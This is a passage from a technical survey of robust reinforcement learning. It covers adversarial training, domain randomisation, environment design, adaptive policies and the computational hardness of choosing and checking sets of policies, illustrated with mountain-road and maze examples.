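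Wang and colleagues similarly observe that the cases where the robust Bellman equation fails are closely tied to the policy's ability to learn about its environment while acting. Under rectangular uncertainty, the hiker learns nothing about the slope from seeing that the ford is high, but if temperature links the two, he can infer that the slope is safe.

But linked transitions do not always make a set of policies worthwhile. Goyal and Grand-Clément study uncertainty in which every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of a few factors. In their medical example, the factors might be genetic or physiological traits that affect how a patient's health changes in every state. The same factor can affect many states, which links their transitions, but each factor varies independently of the others. For rewards that depend only on the state and action, they prove that the optimal robust policy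 is still efficient to compute and that duality still holds. So in this family, too, adding policies to the set can't raise the worst-case return.

### Training a policy against an adversary

A walking robot has infinitely many states, so nobody can update them one by one. Researchers instead train neural networks, and many treat the max-min problem as a game between the policy and an adversary that changes the environment.

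The best-known early method is robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017. One network, the policy, controls the robot, and another, the adversary, applies limited forces to it, such as pushes on the foot of a one-legged hopper. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's. Training alternates between the two networks, so the policy keeps training against the disturbances that currently reduce its reward most. *One Solution is Not All You Need* later used RARL as a baseline for its policy sets.

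Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, point out that such games can settle on a policy that doesn't solve the max-min problem. Both networks learn by small steps, and they can stop at a point where no small step helps either side. One remedy, from Vinitsky and colleagues (2020), is to train the policy against a population of adversaries. This method uses a set of opponents but still trains only one policy.

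Other methods let the adversary set the physical parameters directly. M2TD3 (Tanabe and colleagues, 2022) uses a critic network to estimate the return from a state, an action and a set of environment parameters. The adversary adjusts the parameters to lower this estimate, while the policy, or actor, adjusts its actions to raise it.

IWOCS, a method by Zouitine and colleagues, solves environments one at a time as ordinary problems instead of solving a game. After solving the first environment, it searches for the one in which the resulting policy does worst, solves that too, and adds it to a list. The next policy scores each action by its lowest optimal value over the listed environments and takes the highest-scoring one. The process repeats until the policy's actual worst-case return matches the predicted one.

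The first test of IWOCS used a small grid with three windy corridors. The chance of a gust that knocks the walker back was α in the first corridor, α³ in the second and α⁶ in the third, with 25 possible values of α up to 0.5. IWOCS found the worst environment after two rounds and reached the same value as the robust Bellman update. In general, it may stop too early because its search can miss the worst environment. IWOCS also depends on duality, because it looks for the environment with the smallest optimal return, which gives the full-information bound, and assumes that one policy can achieve this bound. In a family like the mountain roads, where no single policy reaches the bound, the predicted return would be too high.

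For some uncertainty sets, the adversary is unnecessary because a formula gives its best move. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) considers sets that contain all models within a fixed distance of a nominal one. For these sets, the robust update is the ordinary update minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the allowed distance and with how much values differ between states, since a wrong transition matters little if every next state is about equally good. These formulas make each update about a hundred times faster than in earlier robust methods of its kind.

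### Robustness from random behaviour

Some robustness comes from a method that many researchers already use for other reasons. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards a policy for earning reward and also for keeping its actions random. Entropy measures the randomness. The objective is

J_ent(π; P, r) = expected sum of [ reward + α · entropy of the action choice ]

where α sets the weight of the second term. Eysenbach and Levine, in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a goal. The standard method learned one route, and the maximum-entropy method learned to use many. When they put an obstacle in the way, the first policy almost always hit it, while the second often got round. The hiker who tossed a coin at the trailhead benefited in the same way, since a single fallen tree could not block both his routes.

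They also prove a bound. For an episode of T steps with positive rewards, and with α = 1,

min over P′ of J_ent(π; P′, r) ≥ exp( J_ent(π; P, r̄) + log T )

The minimum is over environments P′ close enough to the training environment P. The reward r̄ on the right is a pessimistic version of r, equal to (log r)/T plus the entropy of the next state. Training on r̄ in the unperturbed environment therefore raises a lower bound on worst-case performance. The logarithm heavily penalises rewards near zero, which favours policies that receive some reward at every step over those that occasionally receive a large one.

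The result has several limits. It applies to a policy trained on r̄, so a policy trained on r has no such guarantee for r itself. The allowed environments depend on the policy, so two policies may have guarantees against different changes. The left-hand side also includes the entropy bonus, so the bound does not guarantee reward alone. A policy that randomises among routes still takes the blocked one some of the time.

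### How well the trained policies hold up

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues compared fourteen robust learning methods with six standard ones under 220 disturbances. On a 0-to-100 scale set by two fixed reference returns, the robust methods led by 10.3 points at the mildest of four severity levels and by 5.1 at the most severe. Both groups did worse as the disturbances grew. When they combined several kinds of disturbance on two robot tasks, the strongest robust methods fell below half their normal scores.

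A method's intended purpose poorly predicted its strengths. ATLA-SA, which trains against disturbed observations, was also the best defence against disturbed actions. Among methods that learn by interaction, a form of domain randomisation, which varies the environment at random and has no adversary, did best under changed dynamics in a comparison that included RARL. These scores are averages over a grid of disturbances, so they don't show which method has the best worst-case performance.

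Even measuring a worst case is difficult. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested policies against adversaries that falsify a robot's observations within a set limit. Earlier studies typically used 30 to 200 adversaries per policy, while this one used 2,328. The training settings that produced the strongest adversaries against one defence were often ineffective against another, so testing against only a few adversaries can make a policy look safer than it is.

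With the longer list, some scores fell sharply. WocaR-RL scored 5,666 on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, when nobody interfered, the highest of the six robust methods compared, but −89 under the strongest attack. Advis, the method Andam and colleagues propose, went from 4,781 to 4,111. These tests changed the robot's observations, not its dynamics, but the same difficulty arises with any family too large to search completely. The reported worst case is the worst that someone has found, and the true one may be lower.

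### Are robust policies too cautious?

Critics of worst-case training usually say that it gives up too much performance in ordinary conditions. On Hopper, Advis had the best worst-case score of the six methods, 1,569, but the lowest undisturbed score, 2,600. The method with the highest undisturbed score, 3,555, scored 1,129 in its worst case. Whether an extra 440 points in the worst case are worth losing 955 in normal use depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm a fall does, so the trade may be a good one for a robot that carries a patient.

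Much of the conservatism comes from the uncertainty set, and the simplest way to reduce it is to use a smaller set. Nilim and El Ghaoui argue against giving every transition probability its own interval, because such sets describe statistical error badly and lead to very conservative policies. Sets based on the likelihood of the data describe that error better. But a smaller set protects against fewer environments, so shrinking it only to get a less conservative policy defeats its purpose.

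Linking the unknowns removes impossible combinations, such as the flooded ford with the icy slope, but keeps the individual extremes. Goyal and Grand-Clément compared their factor model with an s-rectangular one on two problems, and the factor model's policy had better returns in both the worst case and the nominal environment. Removing impossible combinations is the most convincing answer to the complaint, because the designer gives up no real protection. However, the designer must know how the unknowns depend on each other, and the problem becomes intractable again if the links are too general.

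A designer can also keep the same uncertainty set and choose more carefully among the policies that are optimal for it. Suppose policy D on the mountain roads returns 8 when the tunnel is open and 6 when it is closed. It has the same worst-case return as C, so the max-min objective ranks them equally, although D is never worse than C and sometimes better. Best-effort methods, which Engelen and colleagues credit to Abate and colleagues (2026), choose between such policies without lowering the worst-case return. They can't help if every policy that does better in ordinary conditions has a slightly lower worst-case return.

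Engelen and colleagues attribute the problem to committing to a single policy. If the dynamics are fixed and the operator can learn something about them after deployment, always acting as if the hardest environment were the real one is wasteful. The cautious policy is easier to defend when conditions may change at every step, because the operator then has no such knowledge to use.

In *ADARL*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) object to the caution and also to the search itself, because finding the worst environment at every update takes a lot of computation in large problems. They instead draw the dynamics at random from a region around a reference model, and rely on practice in many environments to make the policy robust. They also restrict the policy's complexity so that it doesn't fit the details of any one environment too closely. On simulated robots, their method outperformed a standard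 algorithm and two robust ones.

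## Training on random environments: domain randomisation and adaptive policies

A designer can avoid searching for the worst environment by stating how likely each environment is. In domain randomisation, a policy trains on environments drawn at random from a probability distribution ρ over the family. The aim is to find the policy that attains

max over π ( average of J(π, M) over environments M drawn from ρ )

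Roboticists often use domain randomisation to prepare a policy in simulation for a real machine. It produces a single policy, which is a strong alternative to a policy set if it has memory.

### The training loop

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Engineers build a simulator and calibrate it against the real machine, so that random variations around it are likely to cover the machine's true behaviour. They choose which parameters to vary, such as friction or the appearance of objects, and a range for each. At the start of each training episode, new parameter values are drawn at random and stay fixed until the episode ends. The policy is not given these values. After each batch of episodes, an ordinary learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average return.

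The finished policy runs on the real machine without further training. In 2016 Sadeghi and Levine trained a vision-based controller for a quadrotor entirely on synthetic scenes. In 2018 OpenAI used the method to train a robot hand to manipulate objects in its grip.

This loop never computes a minimum, so it needs little beyond ordinary training. The hard part is choosing the distribution ρ. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wider distribution covers larger simulator errors but makes learning harder and may make the policy more conservative.

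### How the distribution decides the policy

Suppose the three mountain-road environments M0, M1 and M2 each have probability 1/3. Policy A, which takes the tunnel, has an average return of (10 + 0 + 10)/3 = 6.67. B (the pass) and C (the long road) both average 6. Domain randomisation therefore selects A, whose worst-case return is 0. A is the right choice for a driver who crosses many times under conditions that vary with these probabilities, but a bad one for a driver who finds the tunnel shut all winter.

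Changing the training distribution can change which policy is best. If M1 has probability p₁ and M2 has probability p₂, the averages are 10(1 − p₁) for A, 9(1 − p₂) for B and 6 for C. B is best, with an average of 8.1, if the tunnel is shut in half of the training episodes and the pass in a tenth. C is best only if p₁ is above 0.4 and p₂ is above 1/3, so one road or the other would have to be shut in more than 73% of episodes.

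Such weights may be useful for training even if they are wildly unrealistic as a forecast. Under the least favourable weights from the minimax theorem, 10/19 on M1 and 9/19 on M2, C has the highest average, 6, which equals the single-policy robust value. Several methods therefore keep the training loop but change the weights as the policy learns.

### More weight on the bad cases

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) presents an early method that discards the good runs and maximises the average return over the worst fraction ε of environments. With ε = 1 this is domain randomisation, and as ε shrinks it approaches the worst-case objective. On the mountain roads with equal weights, A and B have a return of 0 in their worst third of environments and C has a return of 6, so ε = 1/3 selects C. A is best only when ε is above 5/6.

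In the tests on Hopper, a one-legged robot, each iteration drew 240 versions of the robot that differed in torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and inertia. The policy ran once in each version, and the update used only the worst fraction ε of the runs, which is 24 runs for ε = 0.1. A small ε made learning unstable at the start, so the first 100 of the 200 iterations used every run. The returns below come from a grid of test versions.

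| Training | Mean | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average version | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| ε = 1 (domain randomisation) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Compared with plain domain randomisation, ε = 0.1 more than doubled the tenth-percentile return and lowered the mean by 5%. Returns did not improve steadily as ε fell, however. Both low percentiles were worse at ε = 0.5 than at ε = 1, and going from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the fifth percentile by only 44 points while lowering the tenth percentile and the mean. A return above 2,500 roughly means that the robot stayed upright throughout, so all of these policies probably still fell in at least one test in twenty. Objectives of this kind are still in use, and *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues,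 2026) describes them as a less conservative alternative to worst-case training.

EPOpt either uses a run or drops it. A smoother rule samples an environment more often the further the policy falls short there. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, apply such a rule to a finite list of tasks. Each task i has a target return, and gᵢ is the policy's shortfall, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The probability of practising task i moves towards

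qᵢ = exp(η gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(η gⱼ)

With η = 0 all tasks are equally likely, while a very large η puts almost all the practice on the worst one. If the current policy is A and the targets are the optimal returns, the shortfall is 1 in M1 and 0 elsewhere, so η = 2 gives M1 79% of the practice.

Under those weights, B has the highest average return. But if the learner switches to B, most of the practice moves to M2, where B fails, and A is best again. To avoid such swings, the algorithm, DRATS, changes the weights gradually and keeps every task's probability at or above a minimum. Corrado and colleagues prove that the largest shortfall approaches its lowest attainable value at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds. The proof assumes a policy learner with a guarantee that deep networks generally lack. On simulated robot-arm benchmarks of 10 and 50 tasks, DRATS needed less data than other task-sampling methods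 and did better on the worst task.

The DRATS policy also receives the task's label as an input. It can therefore behave differently in each task, whereas the driver who doesn't know which road is shut has to use the same policy in all three environments.

### Environments designed for regret

When a family of environments is too large to list, another network can generate the training environments. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) calls this approach unsupervised environment design. The simplest version samples environments at random. Another version trains the generator to minimise the policy's return, but in a maze such a generator learns to wall off the goal, so the policy gets no reward whatever it does and has nothing to learn from.

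PAIRED trains three networks and rewards the adversary for high regret instead of low return. The adversary places the start, goal and walls of a maze. Two policies, the protagonist and the antagonist, then make several attempts at the maze. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist train to increase this estimate, and the protagonist trains to reduce it.

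An impossible maze now gives the adversary no reward, because both policies fail. Policies get a higher return for solving a maze faster, so the adversary's reward is highest for the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. The mazes become harder as the protagonist improves.

Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists on hand-designed mazes that were not used in training. In one, Labyrinth, PAIRED's policies reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for policies trained with a return-minimising adversary and 0% for those trained with domain randomisation. In another maze, the success rates were 18%, 0% and 0%, respectively. Each percentage comes from ten trials for each of five training runs, so the values are approximate, but the order of the methods is clear.

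In theory, PAIRED's protagonist minimises its largest regret if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) object that training isn't guaranteed to reach one. They replace the generator with adjustable probabilities over a fixed list of environments and add a bonus for spreading those probabilities out. For a fixed policy, the best probabilities then follow the same exponential formula as in DRATS. Their method provably converges, though only to a local solution. In experiments that relaxed some of the proof's assumptions, it outperformed earlier methods in two of three test domains. They also note that plain domain randomisation can perform about as well as these methods in simple environments but does worse in complex ones.

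Regret is hard to estimate because it depends on the optimal return. One common estimate uses the best return achieved so far instead. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), a successor to PAIRED, stores random environments with high estimated regret and replays them. ACCEL also makes small edits to the stored environments.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that estimating regret from the best return so far can fail in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the only route and the policy must first fetch a key. If no run has succeeded in a maze, the best return is 0 and the estimated regret is about 0 too, so training neglects the mazes the policy most needs to practise. They instead base their estimate on runs that went worse than the policy's value estimates predicted. This estimate improved every environment-design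 method they tried it with.

Another way around the problem is to drop regret and score environments by p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate. This score is highest when the policy succeeds half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects environments this way. The score favours environments that are useful for learning now, which may not be the ones with the largest regret.

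### Rare situations and wrong goals

A policy can achieve a high average return even though it has learned the wrong goal. The mouse that runs to the corner of the maze instead of to the cheese is an example of goal misgeneralisation, because it remains competent in new mazes but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show how easily this can happen. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the policy's average return is within ε of the best possible. If the cheese is away from the corner in at most a fraction ε of the training mazes, the corner-seeking policy meets this condition, since it loses at most 1 in each of those mazes.

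Regret gives much better protection in theory. When the policy can see the whole maze, zero regret is attainable in every maze, so a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum loses at most ε on average under any distribution over the family, including one in which the cheese is never in the corner. On the mountain roads, the driver can't see which road is shut, and each of the three policies has a regret of at least 4 in at least one case, so the guarantee is correspondingly weaker.

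The experiments broadly agree with the theory. Domain randomisation produced mice that went to the corner until about 10% of training mazes had the cheese elsewhere, while 1% was enough for the regret-based methods. In a harder task with keys and chests, however, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it had to estimate the optimal return from past runs. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed the optimal return exactly, ACCEL performed well in all three tasks at every non-zero share they tried, down to one maze in 100,000. The weakness was therefore in the estimate of regret, and outside small test problems regret usually has to be estimated.

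### What memory adds

Changing the training weights can produce a better single policy, but that policy still can't exceed the single-policy robust value. Giving the policy memory raises the robust value it can achieve.

Suppose the driver must cross the mountains every day for H days, and a road that is shut stays shut. On the first day he takes the pass. If it is open, he keeps using it and gets 9 a day. If it is shut, he gets 0 that day and then takes the tunnel for 10 a day. His worst-case total is the smaller of 9H and 10(H − 1). For H = 3 this is 20, more than the 18 from the long road. When H is at least 10, it averages 9 a day, which is the full-information bound.

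This single policy contains A, B and a rule for choosing between them, so it is a policy set together with its selector. If the journey repeats often enough, it guarantees as much as the pair does for a driver who knows which road is shut. It can still have regret, because when both roads are open, a driver following it stays with the pass and never discovers that the tunnel would return 10.

A recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past observations from step to step, can learn such a rule. Recognising the environment raises the average return over random environments, so domain randomisation already rewards it.

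Chen and colleagues (2021) analysed how much this can achieve, assuming that the real environment is one of M simulated ones, that training samples them uniformly, and that training finds the policy with the highest average return among all policies with memory. They measured the sim-to-real gap, which is the policy's regret in the real environment over a run of H steps. This gap grows no faster than about √H, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. If every pair of environments differs clearly in at least one state and action, the gap grows no faster than a power of log H. A memoryless policy has no such guarantee. For example, Policy A loses 9 every day that the tunnel is shut, however many days there are.

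The proof also explains how maximising an average can protect the worst case:

1. Suppose some adaptive policy has a regret of at most c in every environment.
2. The policy from domain randomisation has the highest average return, so its average regret is also at most c.
3. Regret is never negative, so its regret in any one of the M equally likely environments is at most M × c.

The remaining task is to find an adaptive policy with a small c. When the environments differ clearly, the policy can take the actions that best tell them apart, rule out the environments that don't fit the observations, and then follow the optimal policy for the one that is left.

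The factor M makes the guarantee weak for a large family. For an infinite family, training must have a reasonable chance of drawing environments close to the real one, and the policy's return must change smoothly between them. The bounds also require mistakes to be reversible, meaning that the policy can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps. If the first wrong move can wreck the robot, the gap may grow in proportion to H. Chen and colleagues prove that even when mistakes are reversible, no adaptive policy can in general keep the gap below the order of √H, whereas a driver who learns in advance which road is shut has no such gap.

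Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the worst-case objective. They study fixed environments for which the robust Bellman update fails, as it does for the actuator with a single unknown slip. They construct a policy with memory that becomes optimal for these environments in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

Adaptation can also fail if the policy starts with a mistaken belief about which environments are likely. *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables* (2022) addresses this by optimising for the worst belief in a set of plausible ones. A slower remedy is to correct the training distribution with real data. Rajeswaran and colleagues placed the true Hopper far outside their initial distribution, then revised the distribution and retrained after each trial. They had a good policy after 11 episodes, whereas learning without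 a simulator would have taken more than 20,000.

Zhang and colleagues showed that robots can gain a great deal by correcting their commands during a run in response to what they have just observed. But they compared policies with and without these corrections, so their test doesn't settle how adaptive policies compare with sets of policies.

### A separate set or one adaptive policy

A set of separate policies is easiest to justify when people have to approve the policies or carry them out. A reviewer can check each policy on its own. If one network contains several behaviours, there is no clear boundary between them, so the reviewer must also check how the network responds to different histories, including misleading ones.

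A set also has the advantage when the environment becomes known before the first action, especially if an early mistake would be irreversible. The designer could instead give the environment's label to a single network, as in DRATS, and get a different behaviour for each environment without limiting the number of behaviours to k. The choice then again depends on whether someone must approve the behaviours separately.

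Domain randomisation and environment design both need a simulator that can produce the relevant variations. Kumar and colleagues train in a single environment because engineers sometimes can't vary the environment or don't know which variations to choose. For example, a policy trained on varied friction may have learned nothing about handling a broken motor.

The case for an adaptive policy is just as strong when a good simulator exists and nobody will identify the environment in advance. An adaptive policy needs no separate trials of each member, and it can respond when conditions change during the run. It also doesn't have to divide a continuous range of conditions among k fixed behaviours. For example, a network with memory can adjust to levels of friction that fall between the five for which a set of five policies was prepared, where those policies must compromise. If mistakes are reversible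 and the run is long, the reward lost while identifying the environment becomes small per step.

Approving a set also requires checking both its members and the rule that chooses among them, because a bad choice can undo the benefit of good members. Lutz and colleagues describe 2026 work by Luque-Cerpa and colleagues that combines the two approaches. A learned monitor observes conditions throughout the run and selects among existing controllers, subject to safety requirements. Engineers can inspect the controllers separately, and the system can still change its choice during a run.

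## Why the best set is hard to find and hard to check

A designer who decides to prepare separate policies still has to find a good set. With three roads and three environments, a table of returns settles the matter. In larger problems nobody can write out the table. For several versions of the problem, researchers have proved that no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most of them believe to be false. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem.)

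### How many sets there are

A problem with |S| states and |A| actions in each has |A|^|S| deterministic memoryless policies. The smallest drone-navigation problem that Engelen and colleagues use has 7⁹⁵, or about 2 × 10⁸⁰, and about 2 × 10¹⁶⁰ pairs of policies.

If the environments form a finite list, one can instead count the ways to divide them among the policies in the set, since each environment will use only one policy. The larger rescue problem of Lutz and colleagues has 20 possible layouts, which can be divided among three policies in 580,606,446 ways. For each division, one still has to find a good policy for every group of layouts.

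A large number of policies doesn't by itself make the problem hard. An ordinary MDP has just as many, but the Bellman update finds the best one without listing them, because the best action in a state doesn't depend on what the policy did in earlier states. When several environments share a policy, the best action can depend on those earlier choices. An action that suits one environment may be acceptable only if the policy's action in an earlier state already secured a good enough return in another.

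### One policy is already hard

Lutz and colleagues prove that minimising the largest regret over a finite list of environments is NP-hard even for k = 1. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so an efficient algorithm for it would show that P = NP.

The proof translates a standard NP-hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about policies. A 3-SAT problem gives a list of clauses, each with three conditions joined by "or", and asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The paper's example has two clauses:

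(a or b or c) and (not-a or not-b or d)

The translation makes one environment for each clause and one state for each variable. The process starts in state a, where the policy chooses "true" or "false". If the choice makes the clause true, the process moves to a goal and the policy earns a reward. If not, the process goes on to the next variable, and after the last one it ends without a reward.

| State | Environment 1: a or b or c | Environment 2: not-a or not-b or d |
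|---|---|---|
| a | true → goal, false → b | false → goal, true → b |
| b | true → goal, false → c | false → goal, true → c |
| c | true → goal, false → d | either → d |
| d | either → end | true → goal, false → end |

A deterministic memoryless policy makes the same choices in both environments. If it chooses true at a and false at b, it reaches the goal on the first move in environment 1 and on the second move in environment 2. If it chooses true at a and b and false at c and d, it reaches the goal in environment 1 but not in environment 2. In general, a policy reaches the goal in every environment exactly when its choices make every clause true.

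The published proof assigns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and treats the return as 1 too, but discounting reduces the return to γ when the goal is reached on the second move. In the example, the optimal return is 1 in both environments, but no choice at a reaches the goal immediately in both. Every policy therefore has a regret of at least 1 − γ in at least one environment, even though the formula has a solution. The proof's test, which checks whether the smallest attainable regret is zero, therefore gives the wrong answer.

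Setting the reward for entering the goal from the i-th variable to γ^−(i−1) repairs the proof. With γ = 0.9, the rewards from a, b, c and d are 1, 1.11, 1.23 and 1.37, and each is worth exactly 1 after discounting. Engelen and colleagues scale rewards the same way in their proofs.

After the repair, the optimal return is 1 in every environment, so regret is 1 minus the return and the proof covers both objectives. The best worst-case return is 1 if the formula has a solution and 0 if it has none. This also rules out approximation, because an algorithm that guaranteed even a millionth of the best worst-case return would find a policy with a positive worst-case return whenever the formula had a solution. It would therefore solve 3-SAT.

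Randomised policies weaken this last result. A policy that tosses a fair coin in every state makes a clause with three different variables true with probability 7/8, whether or not the whole formula has a solution. But finding the exact optimum remains hard, because a randomised policy is certain to succeed in every environment only if every combination of choices it might make satisfies the formula. Memory doesn't help here, because by the time the process reaches state b, every environment in which the policy has not yet succeeded has produced the same history.

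Allowing a second member does not remove the difficulty. Suppose a new first state offers two actions, "left" and "right". In the clause environments, only "left" leads to state a. In one added environment, only "right" earns any reward. The member that succeeds in the added environment then fails in all the clause environments, so the other member must satisfy the whole formula alone. With more actions and more added environments, the same argument works for any fixed k.

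A larger limit k can make the best set easier to find. If k is at least the number of environments, the designer can prepare an optimal policy for each. Kurtz describes a similar pattern in operations research, where the uncertain costs form a convex set. The problem is NP-hard for every fixed k, but it can be solved efficiently once k reaches the number of yes-or-no decisions, if the problem with known costs is easy.

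### Why adding one policy at a time can stall

Choosing the best k policies from a pool is NP-hard even when every policy has already been trained and its return measured in every environment. Qiu and colleagues prove a similar result for radiation plans by reduction from the hitting set problem, which asks whether at most k people can be chosen so that every committee in a given collection includes at least one of them. In the version for policies, each person becomes a policy and each committee an environment, and a policy returns 1 in the environments whose committees include that person and 0 elsewhere. The best set then has value 1 if such a choice of people exists and 0 otherwise. Earlier proofs for robust optimisation dealt with yes-or-no decisions, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the problem stays hard when the decisions are continuous, like the intensities of proton beams.

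An obvious shortcut is the greedy method, which repeatedly adds whichever policy raises the set value most until there are k. On the mountain roads it starts with C, the long road, and stays at 6 because adding either A (the tunnel) or B (the pass) doesn't raise the value. With k = 2 it therefore misses the set of A and B, whose value is 9. If C returned 0.01 everywhere, the greedy method would still start with C and would end at 0.01, while A and B together would still have a value of 9.

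*Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (Krause, McMahan and colleagues, 2008) studies the same failure in problems such as placing sensors in a water network. The designer picks k locations, and an adversary who sees them picks the contamination that the sensors detect worst. The set objective has the same form, with policies in place of sensors.

Their analysis uses submodularity, a precise version of diminishing returns. A function F of sets is submodular if a new item adds at least as much to a small set S as to any larger set T that contains S:

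F(S ∪ {π}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {π}) − F(T)

In any single environment, the return of the best member has this property. Adding a policy raises that return by however much the policy beats the current best, or by zero if it doesn't. The best member of T is at least as good as the best member of S, so adding a policy to T can't gain more than adding it to S. In M1, for example, where the tunnel is closed, adding B to {A} gains 9, but adding B to {A, C} gains only 3.

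The minimum over environments doesn't have this property, because a policy can add more value to a set than to a subset of it. Adding A to C leaves the set value unchanged, while adding A to B and C raises it from 6 to 9.

For a submodular function that is zero for the empty set and never falls as the set grows, the greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. An average of submodular functions is submodular, so the guarantee holds for the best member's return averaged over environments. With equal weights on the three road environments, the greedy method picks A first and B second, and this pair is also the best for the worst case.

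For the minimum, Krause and colleagues prove in the conference version, *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum, or even a fraction that shrinks exponentially as the problem grows, unless P = NP. This applies to policy sets too. In the hitting set example, the best value is either 1 or 0, so guaranteeing any positive fraction of it would solve the hitting set problem.

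Their way out is to allow more than k members. The algorithm, called Saturate, searches for the highest target c that it can meet:

1. Choose a target c, and count any return above c as c.
2. Add policies greedily to raise the average of these capped returns, using the best member in each environment, until the average equals c. It can equal c only if every environment reaches the target.
3. If this took too many policies, lower c. Otherwise raise it, and repeat.

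The cap prevents a very good result in one environment from making up for a bad one elsewhere. On the roads with c = 9, the capped returns of A, B and C all average 6, so the three policies tie for first choice. If the algorithm starts with A, it adds B and is finished, but if it starts with C, it needs all three policies.

When returns are non-negative whole numbers, Krause and colleagues guarantee a set value at least as high as that of the best k-member set, using at most αk members, where

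α = 1 + ln( the largest total return of any one policy, summed over the environments )

Suppose a return of 1 means success and 0 means failure, and no policy succeeds in more than 50 environments. Then α is about 4.9, and matching the best five policies may take 24. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can improve this factor by a fixed proportion unless every problem in NP has an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial, which is considered unlikely. In the paper's experiments, the method worked well even without extra members. A similar search works for regret, with each environment's return capped at its own optimum minus the allowed regret.

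The guarantee has limited value for a hospital that can validate only five protocols. It also assumes that the algorithm can check each candidate on a list. Without a list, even one greedy step is hard. In the repaired 3-SAT example, the policy with the highest average return is the one whose choices satisfy the most clauses, and finding it is also NP-hard.

### Covering most environments instead of all

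A designer can also make the problem less demanding by giving up on a few environments. *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks* (Ge, Lanier and colleagues, 2025) looks for at most k policies that include a nearly optimal one for as many tasks as possible. In one example, the tasks are to move at speeds of 10, 12, 20, 22 and 100, and a policy succeeds if it comes within 1 of the target. Two policies, for speeds 11 and 21, succeed in four of the five tasks. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the worst-case objective scores every pair 0, because no pair succeeds in all five.

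Ge and colleagues describe each task by a list of numbers instead of comparing returns. They reason that similar tasks can share a policy, so they look for k points such that as many tasks as possible lie within ε of one of the points in every coordinate. This problem is hard even when k = 1.

The proof starts from the problem of finding the largest clique in a network of people, where a clique is a group who all know one another. Each person becomes a task with one coordinate for everyone in the network. The coordinate is 0 for that person, 1.5ε for each acquaintance and 2.5ε for each stranger. The tasks of two strangers differ by 2.5ε in some coordinate, so no point can be within ε of both. The tasks of a clique's members differ by at most 1.5ε in any coordinate, so one point can cover them all. The largest group of tasks that one point can cover therefore corresponds to the largest clique.

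Large cliques are extremely hard to approximate, and the covering problem is therefore hard to approximate too. With n tasks, no efficient algorithm can guarantee coverage within a factor of n^(1−t) of the best, for any fixed t above 0, unless P = NP. Covering just one task is already within a factor of n of the best, so in general an efficient algorithm can guarantee very little improvement on that.

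The result is limited in two ways. First, the proof needs as many coordinates as there are tasks. For a fixed number of coordinates, Ge and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that covers about 63% of what the best k points would, apart from sampling error. Second, the theorem is about distances between task descriptions, and two tasks with very different descriptions may still share a good policy. If the returns of a list of candidate policies are known, the number of tasks that a set covers is submodular, and the greedy method again guarantees 63%.

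### Checking a given set

Checking a set of policies is easy if the environments form a finite list. With five policies and 100 environments, it takes 500 policy evaluations, each of which means solving a system of linear equations. Checking becomes difficult when the environments form a continuous family, because the worst environment may lie between the ones checked.

Suppose a player will toss two coins that land heads with probabilities x and y, which are unknown and unrelated. She has prepared three bets that each pay 1 if won: that both coins land heads, that the first lands tails, and that the second lands tails. She will learn x and y before choosing a bet. The bets return xy, 1 − x and 1 − y on average.

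The worst case is x = y = 0.618, where all three bets return only 0.382. Both tails bets return less than that only if x and y are above 0.618, and xy then exceeds 0.382. Checking only the cases where x and y are each 0 or 1 would give a set value of 1, because one of the bets is certain to win in each of those cases.

Checking the extremes is enough to find a single bet's lowest return, because the return changes along a straight line as one coin varies and the other is held fixed. But the best return among several bets can be lowest somewhere between the extremes, even though the uncertainty is rectangular (each toss has its own unknown).

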